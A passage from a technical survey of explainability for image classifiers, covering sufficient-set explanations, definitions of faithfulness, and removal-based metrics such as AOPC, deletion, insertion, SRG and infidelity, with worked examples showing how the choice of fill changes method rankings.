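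The search depends on at least one square having an effect when hidden alone. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for the classifier, the search may never refine the squares that contain them, just as occlusion misses both useful segments of EITHER. Danese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their test with up to 16 targets doesn't address it because its classifier was additive, so hiding any one target lowered the score.

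### When several sets are sufficient

Redundant evidence causes a different problem for methods that return one sufficient set. Given EITHER, such a method would return segment 1 or segment 2. The answer is correct, but someone who sees only segment 1 may conclude that the prediction would fail without it.

Examining only one set per network can also distort comparisons between networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX on a picture of a seashell and found that most networks required pixels from the upper part of the shell, while ResNet-152 used a completely different area. They examined only the highest-ranked set for each network and note that others may exist, so ResNet-152 might also have recognized the shell from its upper part.

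One remedy is to return several sets. *Less is More* credits Shitole and colleagues with using beam search to do this, keeping several promising sets at each step instead of only the best one. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies beam search to SLIC superpixels and collects every minimal set it finds that keeps at least 90 percent of the score when the rest of the picture is blurred. For EITHER, a beam of two sets would be enough to find both answers. ReX can also return more than one set, as Kelly, Chanchal and Blake show for a picture of a peacock.

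A full list of minimal sufficient sets can be too long to read. In the earlier zebra example, any five of the 20 coat segments were enough, which makes 15,504 sets. A simple alternative is to find one set, hide it, and repeat the search on the rest of the image. For the zebra, this would return four separate sets and make the repetition obvious. However, it misses any set that shares a segment with one already hidden. If a classifier needs segment 1 and either 2 or 3, the search can't find {1, 3} after hiding {1, 2}, because segment 1 is already hidden.

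The complete explanation for EITHER is {1, 2}, because hiding only one of these segments would not change the prediction. A classifier that needs both segments would have the same complete explanation but a different list of sufficient sets.

Requiring the explanation to be one connected region makes it easier to read but restricts the search further. The bachelor's thesis *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností* (Halmazňa, 2026) searches for such a region among neighbouring superpixels and reports that this method had the highest insertion score of the masking methods tested on ImageNet pictures. If the classifier needs two cues on opposite sides of a picture, a connected region can include both only by also including segments between them.

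### What a sufficient set shows

In *EXP-CAM* (2025), a network still labeled a picture "otter" with high confidence when a learned mask left only about 2 percent of the pixels visible, mostly facial features and fur. Those pixels, together with the fill that replaced the rest, are therefore enough for the label. But the network may have relied on other evidence in the original picture, where the rest of the otter and its surroundings were also visible and could have been enough on their own.

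The fill may also be partly responsible. Kelly and Chockler point out that the empty set is sufficient if the classifier already gives a completely masked image the label in question. For example, on the vision transformer that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when parts of a brain scan were blackened, a search for a small set that keeps the label "healthy" could succeed with almost no evidence from the scan. Running the classifier on the fill alone is a quick way to detect this.

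If a learned mask can choose each pixel separately, the network can respond to the outline of the mask as well as to the image. Penalizing rough masks limits this, and using fixed segments limits it more.

The size of the set also partly reflects how well the network handles the fill. Across 15 networks, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found that the average sufficient set covered 5 to 25 percent of the picture, depending on the network, and was largest for the Inception networks. They note that virtually every masked image is out-of-distribution and that set size seems to indicate how well a network copes with such images. A large set may therefore mean that the network needs a lot of evidence, or that it needs a lot of the picture to offset the masking.

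Kelly and Chockler's definition for multiple contexts deals with part of the problem by requiring the same set to keep the prediction with several fills. Any such set contains a minimal sufficient set for each fill, so it will usually be larger. If the fills include parts of other photographs as well as flat colours, a set that passes is much less likely to keep the prediction only because of one particular fill. Even then, the result applies only to the fills tested and doesn't show which of several sufficient cues determined the original prediction.

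## What faithfulness means and how removal curves measure it

For the three segments of EITHER, occlusion gives attributions of 0, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0. To compare how faithful the two maps are, we need a testable definition. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An attribution map has only one number per segment, which is too little to describe a process, but the numbers imply claims about the outputs f(x_S) that we can test.

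Occlusion's zeros correctly imply that hiding any single segment of EITHER leaves the score unchanged. They mislead only a reader who takes a zero to mean that the classifier ignores the segment. A map's faithfulness therefore depends partly on how one reads it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) makes the same point about linear models. Suppose a model returns 2a + b for two pixels with brightness a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The weights, 2 and 1, describe how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and the products of weight and brightness, 0.2 and 0.9, describe how much the output falls when each pixel turns black. Both maps are correct, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders, and a test that blackens pixels will favour the products.

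Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Three attributions can't reproduce all eight outputs of EITHER or ALL, and any explanation simpler than the model loses some information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist. They want tests that show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

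### Properties that are easy to mistake for faithfulness

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) use a handwritten 3 to illustrate how faithfulness differs from plausibility. A map that highlights the entire digit looks sensible, but much of a 3 also appears in an 8 or a 9. The evidence for a 3 is the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left, and a map of the whole digit doesn't show whether the classifier used them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may believe a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it, which could be worse than having no explanation.

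Overlap with the labelled object is one way to measure plausibility. The Pointing Game, for example, counts how often the highest-ranked pixel lies inside a box around the object. Wang and Wang tested it on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, where each pixel's exact contribution to a class's logit is its weight times its value. The largest contribution was inside the box every time. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. This added the same amount to every logit, so the predictions stayed the same, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100 percent to 0. The contributions to the logits were exact in both cases, but a faithful map of a probability would assign zero to the corner pixel, because the softmax cancels a shift shared by all the logits.

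A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, as with BayLIME and a very confident prior. Stability can also mean that the explanation changes little when the picture changes slightly, rather than when the method is run again. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest difference between the original map and the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. A faithful map can be unstable in this sense. Suppose a classifier uses only a dog's head when one corner pixel is brighter than 0.5 and only its body otherwise, and returns 0.9 in both cases. If that pixel drops from just above 0.5 to just below it, the attribution should move from the head to the body.

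Explanations can even help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's decisions about text by highlighting words. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its decisions. This system would score well in an experiment that measures only how well people perform.

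### Pixel flipping and its area measure

Most faithfulness tests hide parts of the image in the order of their attributions. They rely on the assumption, stated in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), that a feature is essential if removing it significantly lowers the predicted probability.

 Samek and colleagues developed the procedure for colour images, and researchers now usually call it pixel flipping:

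1. Rank the pixels or segments by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one and record the classifier's score.
3. Replace the next one as well, and continue down the ranking.

If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. Let x_k be the image with the top k parts hidden. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop over L steps:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ_{k=0..L} [f(x) − f(x_k)]

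Researchers then average this over many images, and higher is better.

Suppose a map ranks the four segments of an image in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the classifier returns these (invented) scores:

| Number of segments hidden or revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding in ranked order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Revealing in ranked order | 0 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

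The drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the AOPC is 2.8 / 5 = 0.56. After two steps, the AOPC would be 1.1 / 3, or about 0.37, so AOPC values are comparable only when they are computed over the same number of steps.

AOPC averages drops in the score that are all measured from the original image, so it can fall only if the score recovers as more of the image is hidden. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports that AOPC often peaked after 10 to 20 steps and then fell, and attributes this to less important pixels producing smaller drops that dilute the earlier ones. But hiding an unimportant pixel leaves the drop from the original image unchanged, so it doesn't lower the average.

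### Deletion, insertion and IROF

The deletion score is the area under the curve instead of over it. With t as the hidden share of the image, it is

deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top share t hidden) dt

and lower is better. The trapezoid rule joins the measured points with straight lines. For the four segments, each step covers a quarter of the range, so the deletion score is

0.25 · (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.3125

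The insertion score is the same area for the second row of the table, where higher is better:

0.25 · (0/2 + 0.6 + 0.85 + 0.9 + 0.9/2) = 0.70

Other papers compute the area differently. Gevaert and colleagues average the scores after each removal and leave out the original image's score, which gives a deletion score of 0.2. Blücher and colleagues add up all five scores and divide by four, which gives 0.425. These differences are large with a few segments but small with hundreds of steps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) computes the deletion score by hiding the least relevant pixels first, so higher is better instead of lower.

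IROF (iterative removal of features) applies deletion to segments. Gevaert and colleagues divide each image into about 100 SLIC segments and rank them by the average attribution of their pixels. They point out that a method may score well on pixel deletion by finding a few pixels that disturb the network, but less well on IROF, which rewards finding the right regions. The four-segment calculation is an IROF score, apart from the area formula.

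### Insertion as removal in the opposite order

Insertion seems to be a separate experiment, but it can use exactly the same images as hiding the least influential segments first. In the example, the two procedures have these visible sets:

| Step | Revealing from the top of the ranking | Hiding from the bottom of the ranking | 
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
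| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

Revealing the top k of d segments produces the same image as hiding the bottom d − k if both use the same baseline. The classifier then returns the same scores in reverse order, so the area under the curve is 0.70 either way.

In practice, the baselines often differ. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the RISE paper's convention of using zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. The equality also requires both procedures to run to the end. Gevaert and colleagues hide at most 15 percent of the pixels, to limit how unfamiliar the images become. With such a limit, insertion uses nearly empty images and deletion uses nearly complete ones.

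*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline. This matters less than it seems, because both complete curves run between a full image and an empty one. But a good deletion curve falls while most of the image is still visible, and a good insertion curve rises while most of it is hidden, so the insertion score depends more on heavily masked images. The paper also finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

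### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues combine the two removal orders into one measure:

SRG = area when hiding the least influential first − area when hiding the most influential first

For the four segments, the SRG is 0.70 − 0.3125 = 0.3875. The SRG also equals insertion minus deletion if both use the same baseline. All three ways of computing the area give the same SRG here because the two curves have the same endpoints.

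A deletion score of 0.3125 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score. If random rankings had an average area of 0.5, the map's ranking would improve on them by 0.1875 when hiding segments from the top and by 0.20 when hiding them from the bottom. The SRG is the sum of these two gains, in which the random area cancels out. Random rankings have an average SRG of zero. The highest possible SRG in this example is 0.675, assuming no mask raises the classifier's score above 0.9. A map would reach this value if its top segment alone determined the classifier's score.

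EITHER shows why both orders are useful. The rankings 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 both have an insertion score of 0.75, because segment 1 alone produces the full score. But the second ranking hides segment 3, which is irrelevant, before segment 2, so its deletion score is 0.75 instead of 0.45. The SRG is 0.30 for the first ranking and zero for the second.

### Minimal deletion set

Some metrics record when the predicted class changes instead of how far its score falls. One is the size of the minimal deletion set, which is the smallest number k of top-ranked parts whose removal changes the prediction. If the original class still leads after one of the four segments is removed, but scores 0.2 to another class's 0.3 after two are removed, k is 2. The value of k depends on the ranking, and removing fewer parts in a different order might also change the prediction. In Møller and colleagues' tests on a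 ResNet-50, the prediction changed after an average of 24.2 percent of the input was removed in the order ranked by RISE, and 31.3 percent in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients.

Gevaert and colleagues include metrics based on changes in the predicted class because hiding a part can barely lower the original class's score yet raise another class above it. Wang and Wang object to judging an attribution this way, because an attribution for one class contains no information about the others. Suppose the logits are 3 for "guitar" and 2.5 for "ukulele". Hiding the neck lowers both by 2, so the prediction stays "guitar". Hiding the body lowers only the guitar logit, by 1, so the prediction changes to "ukulele", even though the neck matters more to the guitar logit.

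The objection is right about maps of logits but weaker for maps of probabilities, because each probability depends on every class's logit. If these were the only two classes, hiding the neck would leave the probability of "guitar" unchanged, so a faithful map of that probability would rank the body first.

### Metrics that test the size of attributions

AOPC, deletion, insertion, IROF, SRG and the minimal deletion set use only the ranking of the attributions. If the four attributions changed from 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 to 400, 3, 2 and 1, none of these scores would change. Sensitivity-n and infidelity also test the sizes of the attributions, by comparing the attributions of hidden parts with the drop in the model's output when those parts are hidden.

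For sensitivity-n, let H be a random set of n hidden segments. The metric is the Pearson correlation, over many such sets, between

Σ_{i∈H} a_i and f(x) − f(x_{D∖H})

A value of 1 is best. Gevaert and colleagues use 100 random sets of pixels, which are a tiny sample of the possible sets in a large image. They therefore also propose a version that hides segments, and report that it gives a clearer signal on large images. The segment version uses the average attribution of each segment's pixels. This works for LIME maps, where every pixel carries its segment's attribution, but the sum would be more appropriate for Integrated Gradients, whose pixel attributions are meant to be added together.

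Infidelity is the average squared error, and lower is better:

infidelity = average of (β · Σ_{i∈H} a_i − [f(x) − f(x_{D∖H})])²

The factor β rescales the whole map to minimize the error, so that methods with different units can be compared. The original definition also covers changes other than hiding, for which the sum becomes Σ_i I_i · a_i, where I_i is the amount by which input i changes. One common version removes random squares instead of single pixels.

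For EITHER, hiding segments 1 and 2 lowers the score by 0.9, and hiding either of the other pairs lowers it by 0. Three maps with compatible rankings then score as follows:

| Attributions | Deletion | Insertion | Sensitivity-2 | Infidelity (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0 (Shapley) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0 (invented) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.675 (RISE) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.163 |

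Deletion and insertion can't distinguish the three maps. Sensitivity-2 detects that the invented map gives two interchangeable segments different attributions, but it misses RISE's offset, because adding a constant to every attribution doesn't change the correlation. Infidelity penalizes the offset, because β only rescales the map and can't remove a constant. Even the Shapley values have some error, because no set of three numbers can match the drops for every mask. If only one segment is hidden at a time, every drop is zero, so the correlation is undefined.

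### What a good score assumes

Nobody can observe directly what a network relied on, so each of these metrics is a proxy with its own assumptions. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. To infer from a good removal score that a map is faithful, one needs four premises:

1. The hidden part is really gone, so the classifier can no longer use its content.
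2. Nothing else in the image has changed.
3. The classifier's output on the altered image is meaningful, so it reflects how the classifier treats ordinary images.
4. The removal order is representative of the many other ways to hide parts of the image.

The problems with fills described earlier, such as leftover content, added edges and missingness bias, therefore affect these metrics as well as the attributions. They matter more because different maps hide areas of different shapes, so the problems may not change every map's score equally. Wang and Wang found that hiding random pixels initially lowered a network's score faster than hiding the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, which is hard to explain if all the premises hold.

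The premise about the removal order can fail even with a perfect fill. With 49 segments, deletion and insertion together test only 96 of about 563 trillion partly masked images. A segment's effect also depends on when it is hidden or revealed. In the four-segment example, hiding segment 1 first lowers the score by 0.4, but revealing it first raises the score by 0.6. Revealing segment 4 raises the score by 0.1 if no other segment is visible, but doesn't change it if the other three already are.

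If the segments' effects added up, each segment's effect would not depend on the order, and a single curve would determine every effect. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. Møller and colleagues use a weaker condition, monotonicity, under which the best set of n parts always lies inside the best set of n + 1. They prove that, under this condition, the top n parts of the ranking with the highest insertion score are the best set of n parts, for every n. They concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

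The classifier from the discussion of greedy selection violates this premise. It returns 0.8 when segments 1 and 2 are both visible, and otherwise returns 0.1 if segment 3 is visible and 0 if it is not. The best single segment is 3 and the best pair is 1 and 2, so no ranking can be right at both sizes. The ranking 1, 2, 3 has a higher insertion score than 3, 1, 2 (0.40 versus 0.20), even though segment 1 has no effect by itself. Sensitivity-n and infidelity draw masks at random, so they don't rely on one order, but they still need the other three premises when they hide parts of the image.

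## Why the replacement changes the ranking of methods

A removal test is meant to compare attribution maps, but its result also depends on the fill. A different fill can reverse which of two maps scores better, even for a very simple model. Suppose a model's input is two pixels with brightness a and b, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and it returns

f = 2 − 2a + b

At a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the output is 2.7. Hiding the pixels with black or with white gives these results:

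| Fill | Output with a hidden | Output with b hidden | Output with both hidden | Deletion score, a first | Deletion score, b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.625 | 2.075 |
| White | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.375 | 2.325 |

With a black fill, hiding b lowers the output and hiding a raises it, so a map that ranks b first gets the better (lower) deletion score. A white fill reverses both effects, so a map that ranks a first scores better.

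In any linear model, hiding pixel i lowers the output by w_i · (x_i − r_i), where w_i is the pixel's weight, x_i its brightness and r_i the brightness of the fill. The best deletion order runs from the largest drop to the smallest. Occlusion computes exactly these drops for its own fill. It gives pixels a and b attributions of −0.2 and 0.9 with black, and 1.8 and −0.1 with white, so each map scores better on the test that uses the same fill. The maps disagree because "removing" a pixel can mean turning it black or turning it white. Both are correct, since turning a black raises the output by 0.2 and turning it white lowers the output by 1.8.

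### Deletion and insertion under many fills

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for the same effect in real networks. Using a ResNet-50, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with 11 different fills. Some fills were single colours, such as black or the mean colour of the dataset, some were random noise, and the rest were made from the picture itself, for example by shuffling its pixels or scrambling its spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a fill that suits it.

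They also prove two propositions about linear models. With a black fill, the best deletion order ranks pixels by weight times brightness. Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce this order, so all four are optimal. According to the other proposition, when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each hidden pixel, the optimal methods include the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image.

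The second conclusion has the order backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the output by w_i / 2 on average, and it should be added first to the pixels with the most negative weights. In the two-pixel model, noise on a lowers the output by 1 and noise on b raises it by 0.5, but the gradient ranks b first because it is −2 for a and 1 for b. The corrected proposition still supports the paper's argument. The best order depends only on the weights with added noise, but also on each pixel's brightness with black, so no single map can be best under both fills for every image.

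Picard and colleagues show that the same orders are optimal for insertion in a linear model, which suggests that insertion should be as sensitive to the fill as deletion. But on the ResNet-50, the insertion rankings were much more stable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) had already found a similar pattern. With the most relevant pixels hidden first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best when the fill was the dataset's mean colour, and SHAP did best when the fill was random colours. With the least relevant pixels hidden first, the methods ranked consistently under both fills.

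Picard and colleagues think the stability of insertion is misleading. They measured how unfamiliar each partly masked image was to the network by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those for the nearest training image. On average, about 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. An insertion test starts with only fill, so they argue that it mainly rewards maps that make the image look familiar to the network again in the fewest steps.

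Part of this difference follows from the shapes of the curves. A deletion curve starts high and falls, so most of its area comes from the first steps, when the image is nearly complete. An insertion curve stays high once it has risen, so its area is spread over many more steps. In the earlier example with four segments, the first two steps supplied 84 percent of the deletion area and only 37 percent of the insertion area. A large share of the area does not always mean a large effect on the ranking, because a stretch of the curve that is the same for every method adds the same amount to every score. Measuring how much of the difference between methods comes from out-of-distribution images would be more informative.

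On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet, and insertion depended much more on the fill. Insertion is therefore not stable for every model.

### A baseline made for each network

Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information without producing unfamiliar images. They measured how much information each fill removed by how far the network's logits fell as the fill replaced the image. Among the ordinary fills, those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar. The ResNet also confidently predicted a class for most images that contained only fill, so many fills were not neutral.

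They reject inpainting partly because it can prevent a removal test from distinguishing two maps. In one of their examples, one map hid scattered pixels and another hid a more structured area, but a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same picture from both. The two maps would therefore get about the same deletion score, whatever the classifier had relied on.

Their alternative is to construct a separate fill for each network. It is an image chosen to make the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the logits contain only that layer's fixed offsets. To keep the image somewhat natural, they describe it as a sum of wave patterns, fix the strength of each pattern at the average for the dataset, and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns' peaks and troughs fall:

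minimize over φ: ‖h(F⁻¹(m · e^{iφ}))‖²

Here m is the list of fixed strengths, F⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image, and h returns the features that enter the last layer. The resulting images looked very different from one network to another, which supports the view that no single colour or pattern is neutral for all of them.

By the paper's own two measures, this fill was a better compromise than the others. But the construction partly guarantees this result, since it minimizes the features that produce the logits. If those features reached exactly zero, the fill's distance to the nearest training image could also be no larger than the length of the smallest feature vector in the training set. A removal test mostly uses mixtures of the original picture and the fill, and a fill that is neutral alone may not be neutral next to what remains of the picture. The paper's evidence concerns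 the fill's properties and does not establish that tests using the fill rank attribution methods correctly. Constructing the fill requires access to the network's internals, although the test can then be run on maps from any method.

### Does SRG solve the problem?

Blücher and colleagues found contradictory rankings too, and proposed SRG to resolve them. One of their examples compares Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. These are the rankings, from best to worst:

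| Fill | Hiding the most influential parts first | Hiding the least influential parts first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first or last depending on the combination of fill, number of segments and model. The full experiment ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet pictures, using 40 filling strategies that combined five fills, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet-50. Hiding the most influential parts first produced 17 different rankings, and hiding the least influential first produced 23. SRG produced only seven, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom.

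SRG helps because the fill changes how much one method can outperform another. Suppose a classifier gives the original class a probability of 1, and a disruptive fill gives random orders an average area of 0.1. Hiding the highest-ranked segments first lets even a perfect map improve on random by at most 0.1, so small irregularities can decide the order of the methods. Hiding the lowest-ranked segments first lets it improve by up to 0.9. With a mild fill that gives random orders an average area of 0.8, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2. SRG adds the two gains, so their combined limit is 1 with either fill.

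The experiments fit this explanation. As the random-order area increased, the gap between methods grew when the most influential parts were masked first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the least influential were masked first (−0.92). Across the 40 strategies, the standard deviation of LRP's SRG was about 0.02, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the two one-sided gains.

However, SRG cancels only changes in the general level of the curves, not changes in the effect of hiding a particular pixel. In the two-pixel model, a map that ranks b first has an SRG of 0.55 with a black replacement and −0.95 with a white one. The ranking reverses as it does for deletion, because in a linear model insertion and deletion always give the better score to the same order.

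Picard and colleagues tested SRG on 12 attribution methods with ten fills and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. In their appendix they call SRG as unstable as insertion and deletion, but in the main text they say more cautiously that it does not entirely solve the problem. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not tested enough fills that remove a lot of information. This may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Picard and colleagues compared twice as many methods, and a longer list can be reordered in many more ways. Two of Blücher and colleagues' five fills were forms of inpainting, while none of Picard and colleagues' ten was. SRG is probably better than insertion or deletion alone, but a ranking based on SRG with one fill may still change with another.

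Methods that use a fill to produce their maps can have an advantage when the test uses the same fill. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set of maps with all four. The maps made with the same fill as the test did best in three of the tests and were 0.0015 behind in the other. When the test used classical inpainting, Shapley values computed with the mean colour had an SRG of 0.40, which was 0.07 lower than those computed with inpainting but still higher than LRP's 0.35. The matching fill therefore does not explain all of the advantage of Shapley values over LRP in that test.

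### When a random order beats an attribution map

To see how a random order would score, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* averaged the results of 100 random pixel orders, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) adjusted its deletion and insertion results using a map of random noise. If a random order beats an attribution map, the map may be worse than useless, but there are other possible explanations.

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) gives a good example. The paper compared several maps for a ResNet-18, including two versions of its own learned mask:

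| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion, grey fill (higher is better) | Insertion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Learned mask, smoothed | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Learned mask, not smoothed | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The unsmoothed mask did best on insertion with either fill and worst on deletion, where the random baseline did clearly better. The paper concludes that deletion is uninformative in most cases. But one would also expect these results if the mask selects a small area that is enough for the prediction, and the rest of the picture also contains enough evidence for it.

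Suppose a picture has 16 segments, arranged in four groups of four neighbours, and the classifier returns 0.9 if at least one group is completely visible and 0 otherwise. The segments are interchangeable, so no ranking of them is more faithful than any other. If a map ranks neighbouring segments together, hiding segments in that order removes one group after another, and the score stays at 0.9 until the 13th segment, the first in the last group, is hidden. A random order spreads the hidden segments across the groups, and the score drops to zero after an average of about 6.5 segments.

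| Order | Deletion | Insertion | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group by group | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |

The random order scores better on deletion by exactly as much as it scores worse on insertion, even though the fill has no side effects in this example. SRG correctly gives both orders the same score.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, found a similar pattern with a classifier of plant diseases. On 200 pictures, a random order had a deletion score of 0.225, much better than Grad-CAM's 0.356 and the 0.340 of Grad-CAM++, a variant that produced more compact maps. On insertion, random scored 0.902 and the two methods 0.932 and 0.925. They say random did better on deletion because the leaf fills most of the picture and the signs of disease are spread across it, so hiding a compact area leaves plenty of evidence. The 16-segment example supports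 this explanation but weakens their conclusion that the insertion result confirms the maps. A map that keeps neighbours together scores better on insertion even when every segment matters equally, and this could account for a lead of 0.03.

Mandal and colleagues' random scores also show a problem with their test. The reverse of a random order is another random order, so random orders should have the same average score on deletion and insertion if both tests use the same fill and run to the end. In the ResNet-18 comparison, random orders scored 0.13 on both deletion and grey insertion, as expected, but in Mandal and colleagues' test they scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion. The paper describes a single blurred baseline, but the two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps because deletion used a harsher fill.

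Møller and colleagues and *Learn to Rank* (2026), among others, subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference faithfulness. If the two tests use different fills, the difference for random orders is no longer zero, so a positive value does not mean that a map is better than random. For the plant classifier, random orders would rank first at 0.677, ahead of Grad-CAM++ at 0.585 and Grad-CAM at 0.576.

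The fill can also favour a random order, because scattered black dots create many more artificial edges than one black patch of the same total area. Wang and Wang noticed that the three attribution methods that did best in their pixel-flipping test, including the plain gradient, all hide isolated pixels, as a random order does. Methods that hide connected areas, such as Grad-CAM, did worse.

To separate the effect of scatter from the effect of location, one experiment took the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and hid n of them in random order. When n is much smaller than N, the hidden pixels are scattered over an area that Grad-CAM ranks highly. When n equals N, the image is the same as in the ordinary Grad-CAM test. With N between 15,000 and 30,000 out of about 50,000 pixels, this order lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one. Its advantage over Grad-CAM's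 order was largest when about half of the N pixels were hidden.

The experiment therefore indicates that Grad-CAM's locations contain useful information that the ordinary test had obscured. It is less clear that scattering helps because the images are unfamiliar. Hiding scattered pixels also damages every part of the object, whereas hiding a connected patch leaves the other parts intact, as in the 16-segment example. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change how scattered the hidden pixels were without also changing the area they covered.

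Blücher and colleagues report a related result that is harder to explain by redundant evidence. With the fills that disrupted the network most, removing parts in random order beat established methods both when those methods removed the most influential parts first and when they removed the least influential first. In the 16-segment example, by contrast, the random order beat the group-by-group order on deletion but lost to it by the same amount on insertion. When the random order wins both tests, the maps may be poor, or the network may have responded much more strongly to the fill than to the missing content. The second explanation seems more likely because the same methods did better than random with milder fills.

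### Other settings that change the winner

Removal tests differ in more than the fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* fills pixels with a mean colour, records 128 levels of masking, stops at 90 percent and includes only pictures that the network classified correctly. *Learn to Rank* reports the probability-based deletion and insertion scores alongside a test that measures how the network's accuracy falls as pixels disappear. Scores from papers with such different procedures are not comparable, even when they have the same name.

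Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far someone could change the outcome using only settings that are common in published work. They varied the number of pixels hidden at each step, the fill (two kinds of noise or a blur), and whether to normalize the attributions. This gave 18 combinations for each collection of images. They then searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen method over its competitors. These are some of the deletion-type scores, where lower is better:

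| Images and settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, uniform noise | 25.19 | **20.23** | 23.94 |
| Handwritten digits, blur | **19.31** | 22.96 | 24.87 |
| Chest X-rays, starting settings | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chest X-rays, settings chosen for the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chest X-rays, settings chosen for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

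On the X-rays, any of the three methods could get the best score, depending on the settings. The results were harder to manipulate on ImageNet, where the gradient scored best in every comparison listed. Its lead over KernelSHAP still shrank from about 3 percent to less than 1 percent with the settings chosen to favor KernelSHAP.

They also report that the right settings could improve a single method's score, for example from 124.93 to 37.53 for the gradient on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than the changes in ranking. The scores appear to be sums over the steps of the test, so hiding twice as many pixels per step would roughly halve them even if the explanation stayed the same. Comparisons between methods under the same settings don't have this problem.

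As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. They call the result the Mean Resilience Rank:

MRR = (1 / K) · Σ_k rank_k / M

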